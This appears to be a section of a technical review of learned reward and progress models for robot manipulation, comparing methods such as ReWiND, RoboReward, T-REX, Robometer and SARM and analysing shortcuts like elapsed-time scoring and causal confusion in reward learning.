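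### Results on failed attempts

The researchers tested the model on 17 Meta-World tasks that it had not been trained on. For each task, they trained a separate policy and saved six videos from different stages of its training: two failures, two attempts that nearly succeeded and two successes. They then measured the rank correlation between the model's ordering of the three groups and the correct ordering.

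| Model | Correlation with time, successful videos | Ranking of failures, near-successes and successes |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ReWiND without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| ReWiND with a position code on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GVL | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |

Marking every frame improved the correlation with time but made the ranking of attempts worse. Choosing between the two versions by VOC would have meant picking the one that was worse at evaluating failures. Video-Language Critic, which learned to score later frames above earlier ones, shows the same problem more clearly. Its scores followed the order of frames in successful videos fairly well, but it could not rank the attempts.

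Removing other components also lowered the ranking correlation. It fell to 0.62 without the extra wordings that a language model generated for each instruction, and to 0.18 without demonstrations from the test environment. The benefit of rewinding would not have been visible on the training videos, where the correlation with time was 1.00 with or without it.

Zhang and colleagues then used the score to train policies on eight of the unfamiliar tasks. After 100,000 steps, the average success rate was 79%, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results. It was about 40% with Video-Language Critic and near zero with a reward for success alone. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with the score raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while practice with Video-Language Critic raised it from 8% to 10%.

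In all these experiments, the robot also received a bonus when it succeeded. In Meta-World the bonus was 200, while the learned score could add at most 128 over a full attempt, so lingering near the goal never gave more reward than finishing. The results therefore show that the score guides the robot well when combined with a reliable success signal.

The model also failed on some successful videos. In one video, two robot arms passed a sponge between them and scrubbed a plate, but the scores did not follow their progress. The researchers suspect that the sponge was partly hidden and that the large collection of robot data used in training had no two-armed examples.

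### Changing the instruction or the ending

ReWiND's mismatched pairs usually contrast very different tasks, so a model can reject them from the objects alone. RoboReward creates closer contrasts by keeping the video and rewriting the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

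RoboReward gives each video a single grade for its final state:

- 1: nothing relevant to the instruction has changed.
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change towards the goal.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several smaller ones are unmet.
- 4: one minor requirement is unmet.
- 5: every requirement is met.

GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans a different shortcoming for each grade below 5. A smaller language model then writes the new instructions, and GPT-5 mini checks them against the video and the grading scale. If the set is inconsistent, the process starts again.

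The researchers also clip successful videos at early, middle and late points while keeping the instruction the same. Without clipping, every demonstration would end with the task complete, so a model could give every video a 5. GPT-5 mini checks the grades of the clipped videos too, because half of a video may not contain half of the task.

The training set has about 45,000 examples. It includes 7,337 real attempts from RoboArena, with their human scores. For the test set of 2,831 examples, a person verified every grade. Lee and colleagues evaluated 22 models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one:

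| Model | All test data | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the model RoboReward-8B started from | 0.892 | 0.847 |

RoboReward-8B's overall lead over GPT-5 mini is small. GPT-5 mini may have benefited from helping to create the synthetic examples, but RoboReward-8B had trained on thousands of examples made the same way. The RoboArena column largely avoids both problems because its failures are real, and RoboReward-8B's lead is larger there.

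An ablation with the 4B model is more informative about the synthetic examples themselves:

| Training data | All test data | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or new instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Synthetic examples greatly reduced the overall error but made no clear difference on natural attempts. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from a single type of robot, do not prepare a model for the variety in the full benchmark. This is plausible, but much of that benchmark consists of relabelled and clipped videos. Without the synthetic examples, every training video from outside RoboArena had a grade of 5, so the model could have learned to give high grades to any video resembling those datasets. The ablation shows that training on synthetic failures helps a model grade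 other synthetic failures, but not how much it would help with natural failures on robots for which there are no real failures to train on.

RoboReward-8B helped real robots learn. With its grade as the only reward, a policy's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at putting a toy monkey on a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person judged success instead, the rates reached 75% and 90%. With grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, they reached only 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

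None of the clipped videos shows a robot losing progress, because each is the beginning of a successful attempt. This may partly explain why RoboReward rarely lowers its score when progress is lost. Relabelling has not made the model fully sensitive to instructions either. In *CriticHack* (2026), training a policy against RoboReward-8B raised the policy's success rate on a drawer task, but the robot also failed more often by acting on the wrong object.

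### Changing the speed

The model in *WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast the task is advancing, and in which direction, over a short stretch of video. Human operators work at an uneven pace, so the model does not place every frame on a common scale from 0 to 1.

To create training examples, they replay successful demonstrations at speeds that vary smoothly between slow motion and fast forward. They also reverse the direction at random points. From each altered video, the model receives $N = 32$ frames, and the label for frame $j$ is its distance from the first one:

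$$y_j = \frac{i_j - i_0}{C}$$

Here $i_j$ is the frame's number in the original recording, and $C$ is the number of original frames the sequence would span at normal speed. Suppose a shorter sequence has five frames, normally ten apart, so that $C = 40$. If the altered video shows frames 100, 120, 125, 115 and 105, the calculation is:

| Original frame | 100 | 120 | 125 | 115 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
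| Label | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Speed since previous frame | – | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

The speed is the change in the label multiplied by the number of steps, here four. A speed of 1 is the average pace of the training demonstrations, 0 means no progress, and a negative speed means the task is going backwards. The second, third and fourth steps all take the same time on screen but have different labels, so the model can't predict the labels from duration. In the extreme case, repeating one frame with an unchanged label would teach the model directly that time can pass without progress.

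The labels still treat the original recording as steady progress. If an operator paused during a training demonstration, the pause would be labeled with a speed of 1 at normal playback. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by training only on the shortest demonstrations, which contain fewer hesitations.

They used the model to choose which parts of a dataset a policy should imitate. The policy learned from one-second segments, and the researchers kept only those that ended at a speed above 1, giving faster ones more weight. The robot's task was to take a crumpled T-shirt from a bin and fold it:

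| Longest demonstration in the dataset | All data: successes | Selected data: successes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 90 seconds | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 120 seconds | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Even with the 60-second dataset, selection cut the average folding time from 114 to 64 seconds. The policy that imitated everything in the larger datasets often got stuck making small adjustments until time ran out.

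Part of the gain could come from discarding data, so the researchers ran a simulated test with 512 scenes in which a robot put bottles in a bin. Every selection method kept 31.5% of the data. Policies trained on WARP-RM's selection placed 290 bottles an hour, compared with 230 for a random selection and 237 for the full dataset. ReWiND's selection gave 231, about the same as the random selection. Its fractional labels may have been less useful because the demonstrations involved two to six bottles, so halfway through a recording could mean one bottle in the bin or three.

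### What each edit rules out

Each edit makes a particular shortcut unreliable during training, but leaves others available.

| Edit | Shortcut it penalises | Shortcut that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or slowing frames | Raising the score with duration | Following the arm |
| Rewinding | Always raising the score | Following the arm, or recognising reversed footage |
| Clipping | Treating the end of a video as completion | Following the arm |
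| Changing the instruction | Ignoring the instruction | Checking that the right objects and motion appear |

Rewinding, slowing and clipping only reuse frames from successful videos, in which the arm and the object progress together. A score that tracks only the arm therefore gets every label right. None of these edits can produce a run of the cup task in which the arm drops the cup.

Changing the instruction makes this shortcut somewhat less reliable, since the same arm movement can now have a grade of 5 or 1. But the model could still succeed by learning which movement belongs to which instruction. For "wipe the table", it could give a high grade to any wiping motion, even if the gripper isn't holding a cloth.

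### Whether reversed footage resembles a real setback

A rewound grasp looks different from a real drop. When a cup slips from a gripper 30 centimetres above a table, it lands in about a quarter of a second, while the arm stays up or carries on to the shelf. In a rewound grasp, the gripper lowers the cup as slowly as it lifted it, opens and backs away. Other reversals are physically impossible, such as spilled nuts flying back into a cup. A model might therefore learn to lower its score only when it detects signs of reversal, which real setbacks lack because they run forwards.

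Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound videos are implausible, but argue that this should do no harm because a robot will never produce such sequences. This addresses the concern that the model will give odd scores to impossible videos, but not the concern that it will fail to lower its score for possible ones. Yu and colleagues treat the mismatch as a limitation and advise users to check the method on their own task.

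The WARP-RM paper tested the model on 452 T-shirt recordings in which independent annotators had already marked mistakes. In 23 of 24 cases, the model's estimated speed was lower during a mistake than during productive work of the same length in the same recording. This included 12 of the 13 cases from recordings outside its training data. The estimated speed would be lower in a random frame from a mistake than in a random frame from productive work 83% of the time. The robot's actual movement speed would be lower 61% of the time, so the model had learned more than how fast the arm was moving.

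These mistakes ran forwards in time, so the model cannot have relied only on signs of reversal. However, a model that recognised hesitation but not lost progress could also pass this test, because a lower speed need not be negative. Yu and colleagues do show the estimate becoming strongly negative when the robot drops the shirt, but only in one recording.

ReWiND's ablation also suggests that rewinding helps. Rewinding raised the ranking correlation from 0.56 to 0.82, and the failed attempts came from running policies rather than from edited videos. The model may have learned what a setback looks like, or rewinding may simply have discouraged it from counting frames. Either would be useful, but only the first would help it detect a dropped cup. The model receives just 16 frames from each video, so the fall would often happen between frames. The frames would then show the cup in the gripper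 and next on the table, much as in a rewound video, except for the position of the arm.

Testing this question directly requires imperfect executions labeled by people. In *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide 800 of these in Suboptimal-Value-Bench, covering several types of robot, with labels on individual frames. Their own model, World Value Model, had the best results on the benchmark. It builds on a video-generation network, which they expect to follow change over time better than vision-language models trained mainly on still images or widely spaced frames. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* suggests that building on such a network also makes a model less dependent on progress labels alone.

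Liang and colleagues argue in their survey for training on real failures, with labels that let credit fall and identify the cause. They note that larger versions of the same model do little better than smaller ones, which suggests that training data matters more than size. But VLAC-Cut, which learned from executions with failures, setbacks and recoveries, still missed most cases in RRM-Bench-1K where the robot lost something it had already achieved.

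Synthetic failures are easier to produce than real ones. ReWiND trains on about 356,000 existing recordings, and rewinding turns any of them into a new example without a robot, an operator or an annotator. Staging and labelling real failures on that scale would be impractical. Real failures are most valuable where editing cannot produce an equivalent, as when the arm completes its usual motion but leaves the object behind. *DenseReward*, which Liu and colleagues mention in their review for RoboValue, takes an intermediate approach by training on synthesised physical failures.

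## Ranking whole executions instead of frames

Frame ranking, as in Rank2Reward, compares two moments from the same successful video and always treats the later one as better. Trajectory ranking compares two whole executions and trains the score to be higher for the better one. Building such a pair requires knowing how each attempt turned out, so the comparison provides information about outcomes that successful videos alone don't contain.

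### What a comparison rules out

The Bradley-Terry model works for executions as it does for frames, except that it compares totals. If an execution $\tau$ has scores $s_t$ and the total $R(\tau) = \sum_t s_t$, the model's probability that execution $a$ is better than execution $b$ is

$$P(\tau_a \succ \tau_b) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_a)}}{e^{R(\tau_a)} + e^{R(\tau_b)}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability when $a$ is the better execution. In the cup task, an accurate measure of progress gives the successful run a total of 2.5 and the dropped run 0.75. The probability that the successful run is better is $1/(1+e^{-1.75})$, or about 0.85, and the loss is 0.16.

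A score that depends only on elapsed time gives both runs a total of 2.5, so each run has a 0.5 probability of being ranked higher and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Multiplying the scores by 10 doesn't lower this loss, because the totals stay equal. In frame ranking, scaling up the same score lowers the loss towards zero.

What a comparison rules out depends on the failure in it:

| Score | Loss, success against dropped run | Loss, success against stalled run |
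|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Elapsed time | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Position of the arm | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Only the dropped run penalises a score that follows the arm.

The argument also requires executions of equal length. Suppose a successful attempt ends after 5 frames and a failed one continues for 20. A constant score of −0.25 per frame gives totals of −1.25 and −5, so the model ranks the success higher with a probability of 0.98 without using the images.

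### T-REX

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced ranking-based reward extrapolation with T-REX, a method meant to produce policies that outperform the demonstrator. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, which ties the result to the demonstrator's skill. T-REX instead learns from ranked attempts what distinguishes better from worse, so a policy can go further in that direction even when all the attempts are mediocre. The ranking loss also penalizes a reward of zero everywhere, which gives every pair a loss of $\log 2$.

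For each of eight Atari games, the researchers recorded 12 playthroughs by a software agent at successive stages of its training and ranked them by score. The reward network received four frames at a time, with the score and remaining lives hidden. Policies trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the new policy averaged 221.

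The two short clips in each training pair had the same length, so the network could not rank them by length. But the clip from the better game never started earlier in its game than the other clip did. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing clips at random, probably because it avoids comparing the end of a poor game with the start of a good one and encourages rewards that rise as the game advances.

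This rule partly restores the elapsed-time shortcut that ranking whole executions removes. Suppose one clip shows the last three frames of the successful cup run and the other shows frames 1 to 3 of the dropped run. A reward that tracks only elapsed time now totals 2.25 for the first clip and 1.5 for the second, so its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.39.

T-REX worked even with inaccurate rankings. When online workers compared the recordings, their majority choices agreed with the true scores on 59–88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In another experiment, with simulated walking robots, the researchers ranked attempts by when the agent had produced them during training. On most of the datasets, the resulting policies were comparable to those trained with true rankings. Time is useful for ranking whole attempts because the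 agent usually improves during training, whereas the later frames of a failed attempt need not be better than the earlier ones.

### Video-Language Critic

T-REX learns a separate reward for each game. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, trained a single model for many robot tasks by combining frame ranking with a contrast between successes and failures. The model gives a score $S$ to a video $v$ and a written instruction $c$, and its loss for $N$ videos is

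$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\max\big(0,\; S(v^i_{1:t},c^i) - S(v^i_{1:t+1},c^i)\big)$$

The first term pushes the score of each matching instruction and video above the scores of that instruction with other videos and of that video with other instructions. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises any drop in the score during a successful attempt. Failed attempts enter only the first term, as videos that no instruction should match.

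A model trained only on the second term would satisfy it by tracking elapsed time. A model can partly satisfy the first term by checking that the objects in the instruction appear in the scene, as Alakuijala and colleagues point out. A failed attempt in the same scene makes both shortcuts less useful, because it has the right objects and the same duration but must still score lower than a successful one.

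The researchers tested the design on 19 simulated scenes in which the robot could grasp several objects and only one was correct. The model scored the correct execution highest in 80% of scenes without the frame-ranking term and in 88% with it. The difference is less than two scenes, so it is weak evidence that frame ranking adds much.

Video-Language Critic's Meta-World experiments used failures made by replacing 70% of a demonstrator's actions with random ones. On six tasks absent from the reward model's training, policies that received its score and a success bonus succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 41% for the bonus alone. However, these failures may have been too easy to detect. An arm that moves at random looks nothing like one that narrowly misses a cup, so a model can separate failures from successes by their motion. That may be one reason Video-Language Critic did so poorly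 in ReWiND's ranking test, where the failed attempts came from partly trained policies.

### How Robometer uses comparisons

Robometer keeps time labels and adds comparisons. Liang and colleagues attach three small output networks, called heads, to a pretrained vision-language model:

- The progress head gives a probability for each of ten levels of progress at every frame. Its target for successful videos is the time label $t/T$.
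- The success head estimates whether the task is complete at that frame.
- The preference head receives two videos and one instruction, and estimates which video fulfils the instruction better.

The total loss is the sum of the three heads' losses, weighted equally. Weighting either progress or preference more heavily gave worse results in simulation.

Training pairs come from three sources:

| Better video | Worse video | Progress label for the worse video |
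|---|---|---|
| A success, or a more complete attempt | A failed or less complete attempt at the same task | Usually none |
| The task in the instruction | A different task | 0 throughout |
| An excerpt from a success | The same excerpt, rewound or fully reversed | Falls as the frames go back |

Ranking whole executions lets developers use failed attempts that nobody has labelled frame by frame. If a robot drops a cup, developers only need to know that the attempt was worse than a successful one.

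Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the preference head can't use the number of frames as a sign of quality. The frames come from an excerpt with a random start and end. This doesn't hide pace completely, because a long pause can still appear as several nearly identical frames.

Comparisons also help with recordings that continue after the task is done. The researchers watched ten videos from each source and estimated when the task usually ended, typically 80–95% of the way through the recording. If the end point varied too much within a source, they used that source only for comparisons. One such source contributed about 108,000 recordings from a two-armed mobile robot.

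The full training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 recordings, counting different camera views and instructions separately, and covers 21 types of robot as well as people. Around 140,000 of these, or 13%, come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many natural failures the model has learned from.

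### What the comparisons added

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on new recordings from three universities, all of scenes absent from its training data. They compared the full model with one trained only on progress and one trained with comparisons but no failed attempts. The ranking covers failed, suboptimal and successful attempts. The last column gives the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

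| Training | VOC | Final ranking ($\tau$) | Success–failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.31 means that 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. VOC barely changes while the ranking improves greatly, so a team that measured only VOC would have seen little reason to add comparisons. On recordings from one of the robots, however, the progress-only model's VOC was only 0.20.

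Most of the gain came before the researchers added any failed attempts, from comparisons with rewound videos and videos of other tasks. Removing one kind of pair from the full model had these effects:

| Pairs removed | Final ranking ($\tau$) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Failed or less complete attempts | 0.59 |
| Different tasks | 0.56 |
| Rewound videos | 0.48 |

Synthetic setbacks thus contributed more than natural ones in this dataset, although there were far fewer natural failures. The difference between the second and third rows is too small to interpret.

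The comparison loss trains the preference head, but the ranking in these tables uses scores from the progress head, so the argument about $\log 2$ doesn't apply directly to them. The progress scores improved because the heads share a network, and learning to compare attempts changed what that network represents.

The format of the comparison also mattered. When the researchers replaced the preference head with a Bradley-Terry loss, which compares separate scores for each video, $\tau$ dropped to 0.33, about the level of progress-only training. They argue that the shared input works better because the network can relate details across the two videos. This is plausible, but T-REX worked with separate scores, so the advantage may be specific to large pretrained models trained on many tasks.

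Pretraining was essential. A transformer trained with the same objectives but without pretraining had a $\tau$ of 0.01 on the new recordings. The amount and variety of data also helped, but less. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's 45,000 examples, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward-4B.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the original vision-language model on RoboFAC's collection of robot failures, most of them simulated, and compared the result with Robometer, which received no further training. The newly trained model followed frame order better, with a VOC of 0.73 against 0.65, but its $\tau$ was 0.10 against Robometer's 0.44.

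The preference head can also compare two videos directly. On the new recordings, it chose the better of two attempts at the same task 82.5% of the time and the video that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. An earlier method that asks GPT-5 mini to compare only the final frames was right 55.5% of the time on the first test and 65.1% on the second.

### Policy learning and failure detection

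The better rankings carried over to policy learning. On two simulated tasks, each with five training runs, policies learned faster with the full model than with the progress-only version or the one without failures. With the full model, they needed a quarter to a half as much practice as with a success-only reward.

On a real robot, the researchers trained policies offline on a mixture of expert and failed attempts. For one of the two tasks, putting bread in an oven, the data contained 30 successes and 45 failures. Policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded, on average, more than twice as often as those trained with the best alternative. RoboReward did about as well as a success-only reward, partly because it often gave high scores to poor attempts. It had the same weakness when used to detect success while a robot practised moving a bowl, producing 45 false positives where Robometer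 produced none.

To detect failures, the researchers calculated the correlation between Robometer's progress score and time over a short window, and raised an alarm if the correlation was sufficiently negative. A score that tracked elapsed time could never trigger this alarm. The test had 100 attempts at seven tasks, including drops, spills and stalls.

Liang and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.81 for Robometer, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. F1 is a poor guide here, because 70 of the attempts were failures and flagging every attempt as a failure would give about 0.82. Averaged over the tasks, Robometer caught 77% of failures and correctly passed 70% of successes, compared with 69% and 63% for RoboReward. Robometer would still stop three in ten successful attempts, which would be a nuisance in routine use.

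### Other explanations for a ranking

A ranking shows which execution is better but not why, so a model may learn any feature that separates the better executions from the worse ones. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model depends on something that merely accompanies the right outcome in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could confuse running right with getting the coin.

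In a systematic study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and incomplete observations can each make a model more likely to learn the wrong reward. Policies trained on such rewards tended to move into situations outside the training data, where they collected high learned reward but low true reward.

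All three conditions occur in robot video. The background and the style of movement are irrelevant features. Labels can be wrong, as in SOAR, a collection in RBM-1M whose success labels came from a vision-language model. Robometer filtered out 45% of SOAR's recordings. A camera also may not show whether the cup is on the shelf.

In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored longer games in which neither side won decisively. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) examined this kind of error more closely in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, samples many reward functions that fit a ranking to estimate how uncertain a policy's total reward is.

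In the shooting game Beam Rider, they noticed that better policies also survived longer. A reward with a small positive amount at every step might therefore fit the ranking. To check, they wrote a policy that did nothing, which lasted 99,994 steps before the emulator stopped the game:

| Policy | True score | Steps | Predicted total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four trained policies | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 |
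| Doing nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 |

Doing nothing earned only about a twentieth as much learned reward per step, but its total was high because it lasted 34 times as long. That total varied widely across the sampled rewards, however, and was about −1,557 or less under the bottom 5% of them. A cautious engineer could have used that variation as a warning.

The reward had still learned something about the game. Brown and colleagues recorded four human-played games of exactly 1,000 steps each. In one, the player moved and fired convincingly but tried not to hit anything, which resembles the empty-hand run of the cup task. With length equal, the predicted rewards put all four games in the correct order.

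In Breakout, a policy that never released the ball also had a higher predicted reward than four trained policies. The warning was less reliable here because an excellent policy that scored 401 looked even riskier. The researchers then added one game from each of these two policies to the ranking, with the first ranked worst and the second ranked best. The predicted reward for never releasing the ball fell from 41.2 to −5.0, and the excellent policy moved far ahead. Adding these games removed the length shortcut, but someone had to think of the counterexample first.

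In robot data such as RoboArena's, where a failed attempt can run much longer than a success, length can mislead in the opposite direction.

If people control the robot in every success and a policy controls it in every failure, a model can rank the pairs by how human the movement looks. Robometer's simulated experiments create a similar risk because they produce failures by adding random noise to a demonstrator's actions. The same noise procedure produced the failures used for training and testing, and $\tau$ reached 0.92, compared with 0.64 on real recordings. The two tests differed in several ways, but an artificial cue shared by the simulated failures could explain part of the gap.

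A fairer comparison uses successes and failures by the same policy. RBM-1M includes some sources, such as SOAR and RoboArena, in which policies produced both. The movements in successful and failed executions can still differ, for instance if a policy hesitates before it fails, but a reward model can no longer separate them by who controlled the robot.

### When credit should fall

Even a correct ranking leaves the timing of a setback open. These two sets of scores for the dropped run have the same total:

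| Score | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls when the cup drops | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Falls one frame later | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

Both give the successful run a probability of 0.85, so this comparison does not distinguish them. In the second row, the score rises when the robot loses the cup. With a difference reward, the robot would receive 0.25 for that step, the same as for carrying the cup forward.

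A pair does contain some information about timing. The first three frames are identical in the successful and dropped runs, so a score based on single frames gives both runs equal totals up to that point, and any difference must come from the last two. With many pairs that diverge at different moments, a model could identify fairly precisely which events matter. Real executions rarely match so closely, though, and clips don't solve the problem on their own. T-REX's clips inherit the ranking of the whole game, so a clip of a mistake in a good game can outrank a clip of skilful play in a poor one.

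Robometer learns about timing from its progress labels, which decrease only in rewound videos. Natural failures usually have no progress labels. This may help explain why Robometer rarely lowered its score for the corrected mistakes in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*. An attempt with a corrected mistake still counts as a success, so a comparison with a failure favours the whole attempt, including the mistake.

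## Labels tied to stages, errors and final outcomes

Comparing whole executions doesn't show when a setback happened, so several teams add more specific labels to each recording. They mark where a stage of the task begins, where the robot makes or corrects a mistake, or whether the attempt succeeds.

### Stages of a task

People take very different amounts of time to flatten a T-shirt before folding it. Labels based on elapsed time can therefore give a fully flattened shirt any value from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the recording, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SARM*.

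Their remedy is to fix the labels at the boundaries between stages. Annotators watch each demonstration and note the first and last frame of each stage, such as grabbing, flattening and folding the shirt. The researchers then calculate $\bar\alpha_k$, the average share of a recording that stage $k$ takes up. A frame $t$ in that stage gets the label

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}$$

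where $s_k$ and $e_k$ are the first and last frames of the stage and $P_{k-1}$ is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages.

In the two demonstrations of the cup task, one operator works steadily and the other waits four extra steps before grasping. The grasping stage lasts 1 of 4 steps in the first and 5 of 8 in the second, so its average share is 0.44. Stage labels therefore give the frame with the cup in the gripper a value of 0.44 in both recordings, whereas time labels gave it 0.25 and 0.63.

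Within a stage, the labels still rise evenly with time. In the delayed demonstration, the label climbs to 0.35 by the last frame before the grasp, although the operator has mostly been waiting. Each stage's share of the task also depends on its duration, so a slow stage counts for more than a quick one.

SARM uses one network to predict the stage and another to predict the position within it. It also trains on rewound videos, as ReWiND does. Chen and colleagues exclude every demonstration with a serious mistake, so the rewound videos are the only examples of lost progress.

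SARM correctly classified 35 of 36 attempts by a robot policy at folding a shirt, compared with 27 for ReWiND. The attempts were divided equally between successes, partial successes and failures. Without rewinding, SARM classified only 30 correctly, though its error on human demonstrations hardly changed. On a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM's lead was smaller, with 30 correct to ReWiND's 28.

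The researchers then used the scores to train a policy on 200 hours of shirt-folding demonstrations of mixed quality. They gave more weight to segments where the score rose and ignored those where it fell.

| Training data | Folding a flat shirt | Folding a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
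| All demonstrations, weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All demonstrations, weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Selecting quick demonstrations helped with the flat shirt but not with the crumpled one, where the robot has to determine whether the shirt is flat enough to fold. The comparison with ReWiND is the fairest test of the reward model, because both policies used the same demonstrations and weighting rule. Part of SARM's advantage may come from its separate stage network rather than its labels.

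### Marked errors

Stage labels on clean demonstrations never decrease. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* keeps the mistakes in its dataset, ReSTEP, which has 3,156 episodes (about 15.7 hours) of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Of the episodes, 263 contain errors.

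Outside the errors, labels rise evenly between fixed stage boundaries, much as in SARM. During an error of $L$ frames, the label falls by $\beta$ per frame, and afterwards it rises by $\alpha^+$ per frame:

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right), \qquad \alpha^+ = \frac{B - (v-\beta L)}{d-c}$$

Here $v$ is the label just before the error, $\alpha$ is the rate at which it was rising, $c$ is the frame where the error ends, $d$ is the frame where the stage ends, and $B$ is the label at the end of the stage.

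Suppose a stage lasts 100 frames and covers progress from 0.25 to 0.75, so $\alpha$ is 0.005. The robot drops an object at frame 40, when the label is 0.45, and the annotators mark the next 20 frames as an error. Since $v/L$ is 0.0225, $\beta$ takes the smaller value, 0.005, and the label falls to 0.35 by frame 60. The label must then rise by 0.40 over the remaining 40 frames to reach 0.75, so $\alpha^+$ is 0.01, twice the original rate.

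The label correctly falls during an error, but by a rather arbitrary amount, because the fall depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much work the robot loses. A cup can drop from the gripper to the table in a quarter of a second, or about 8 frames in these recordings. With the same $\alpha$, an error that short would lower the label by only 0.04, even if the robot had to start again.

The paper's model, REMORA, keeps a running memory of what each camera has shown and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. Its new estimate is the peak closest to its previous estimate, rather than an average of the plausible levels. On the bottle task, using the median of the distribution instead raised the average error from 0.033 to 0.060.

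The researchers trained SARM on the same labels for comparison:

| Model | Parcels: average error | Parcels: rank correlation | Bottles: average error | Bottles: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 | 0.035 | 0.978 |

The rank correlation is with the progress labels, so lowering the score during an error can improve it. REMORA was more accurate than SARM on parcels, but on bottles their prediction errors were almost the same and SARM had the better rank correlation. The bottle results are more relevant to setbacks, because 25 of the 120 test episodes contained a mistake, compared with 1 of 196 for parcels. Both models trained on the error labels, so the comparison does not show how much those labels helped.

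Every episode in ReSTEP ends in success, including those with errors, so the dataset contains real setbacks but only ones that the robot or its operator corrected. The formula also cannot label an attempt in which the robot never completes the stage, because such an attempt has no frame $d$.

### Comparing moments around a mistake

Annotators can avoid choosing the size of a fall if they only state which of two moments was better. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* does this with a method called ReTVL, for retry-supervised value learning. Its annotators mark a single moment for each mistake, when the operator starts to correct it. Training then compares short clips ending near that moment with clips from shortly before and after. If $h^+$ is the clip that should score higher and $h^-$ the one that should score lower, the loss is

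$$\mathcal{L} = -w\,\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{V(h^+)-V(h^-)}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $V$ is the model's score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The weight $w$ shrinks as $h^+$ gets further from the marked moment, since it becomes less certain that the clip belongs to the same mistake. Frames away from any correction keep their time labels.

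With 30 annotated recordings for each of four real-robot tasks, the model gave the moment before a mistake a higher score than the start of the correction in 74% of comparisons, compared with 8.6% for Robometer. A fairer baseline, trained on the same tasks to predict the number of steps remaining until success, reached 29.6%. In that baseline's training data, the number of remaining steps keeps falling during an operator's mistake if the attempt eventually succeeds.

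The researchers also tried replacing the comparisons with labels that had a dip drawn in by hand. The share of correct comparisons fell from 74% to 49%. Their dips did not follow ReSTEP's formula, but the result suggests that the shape of a hand-made target can do some harm.

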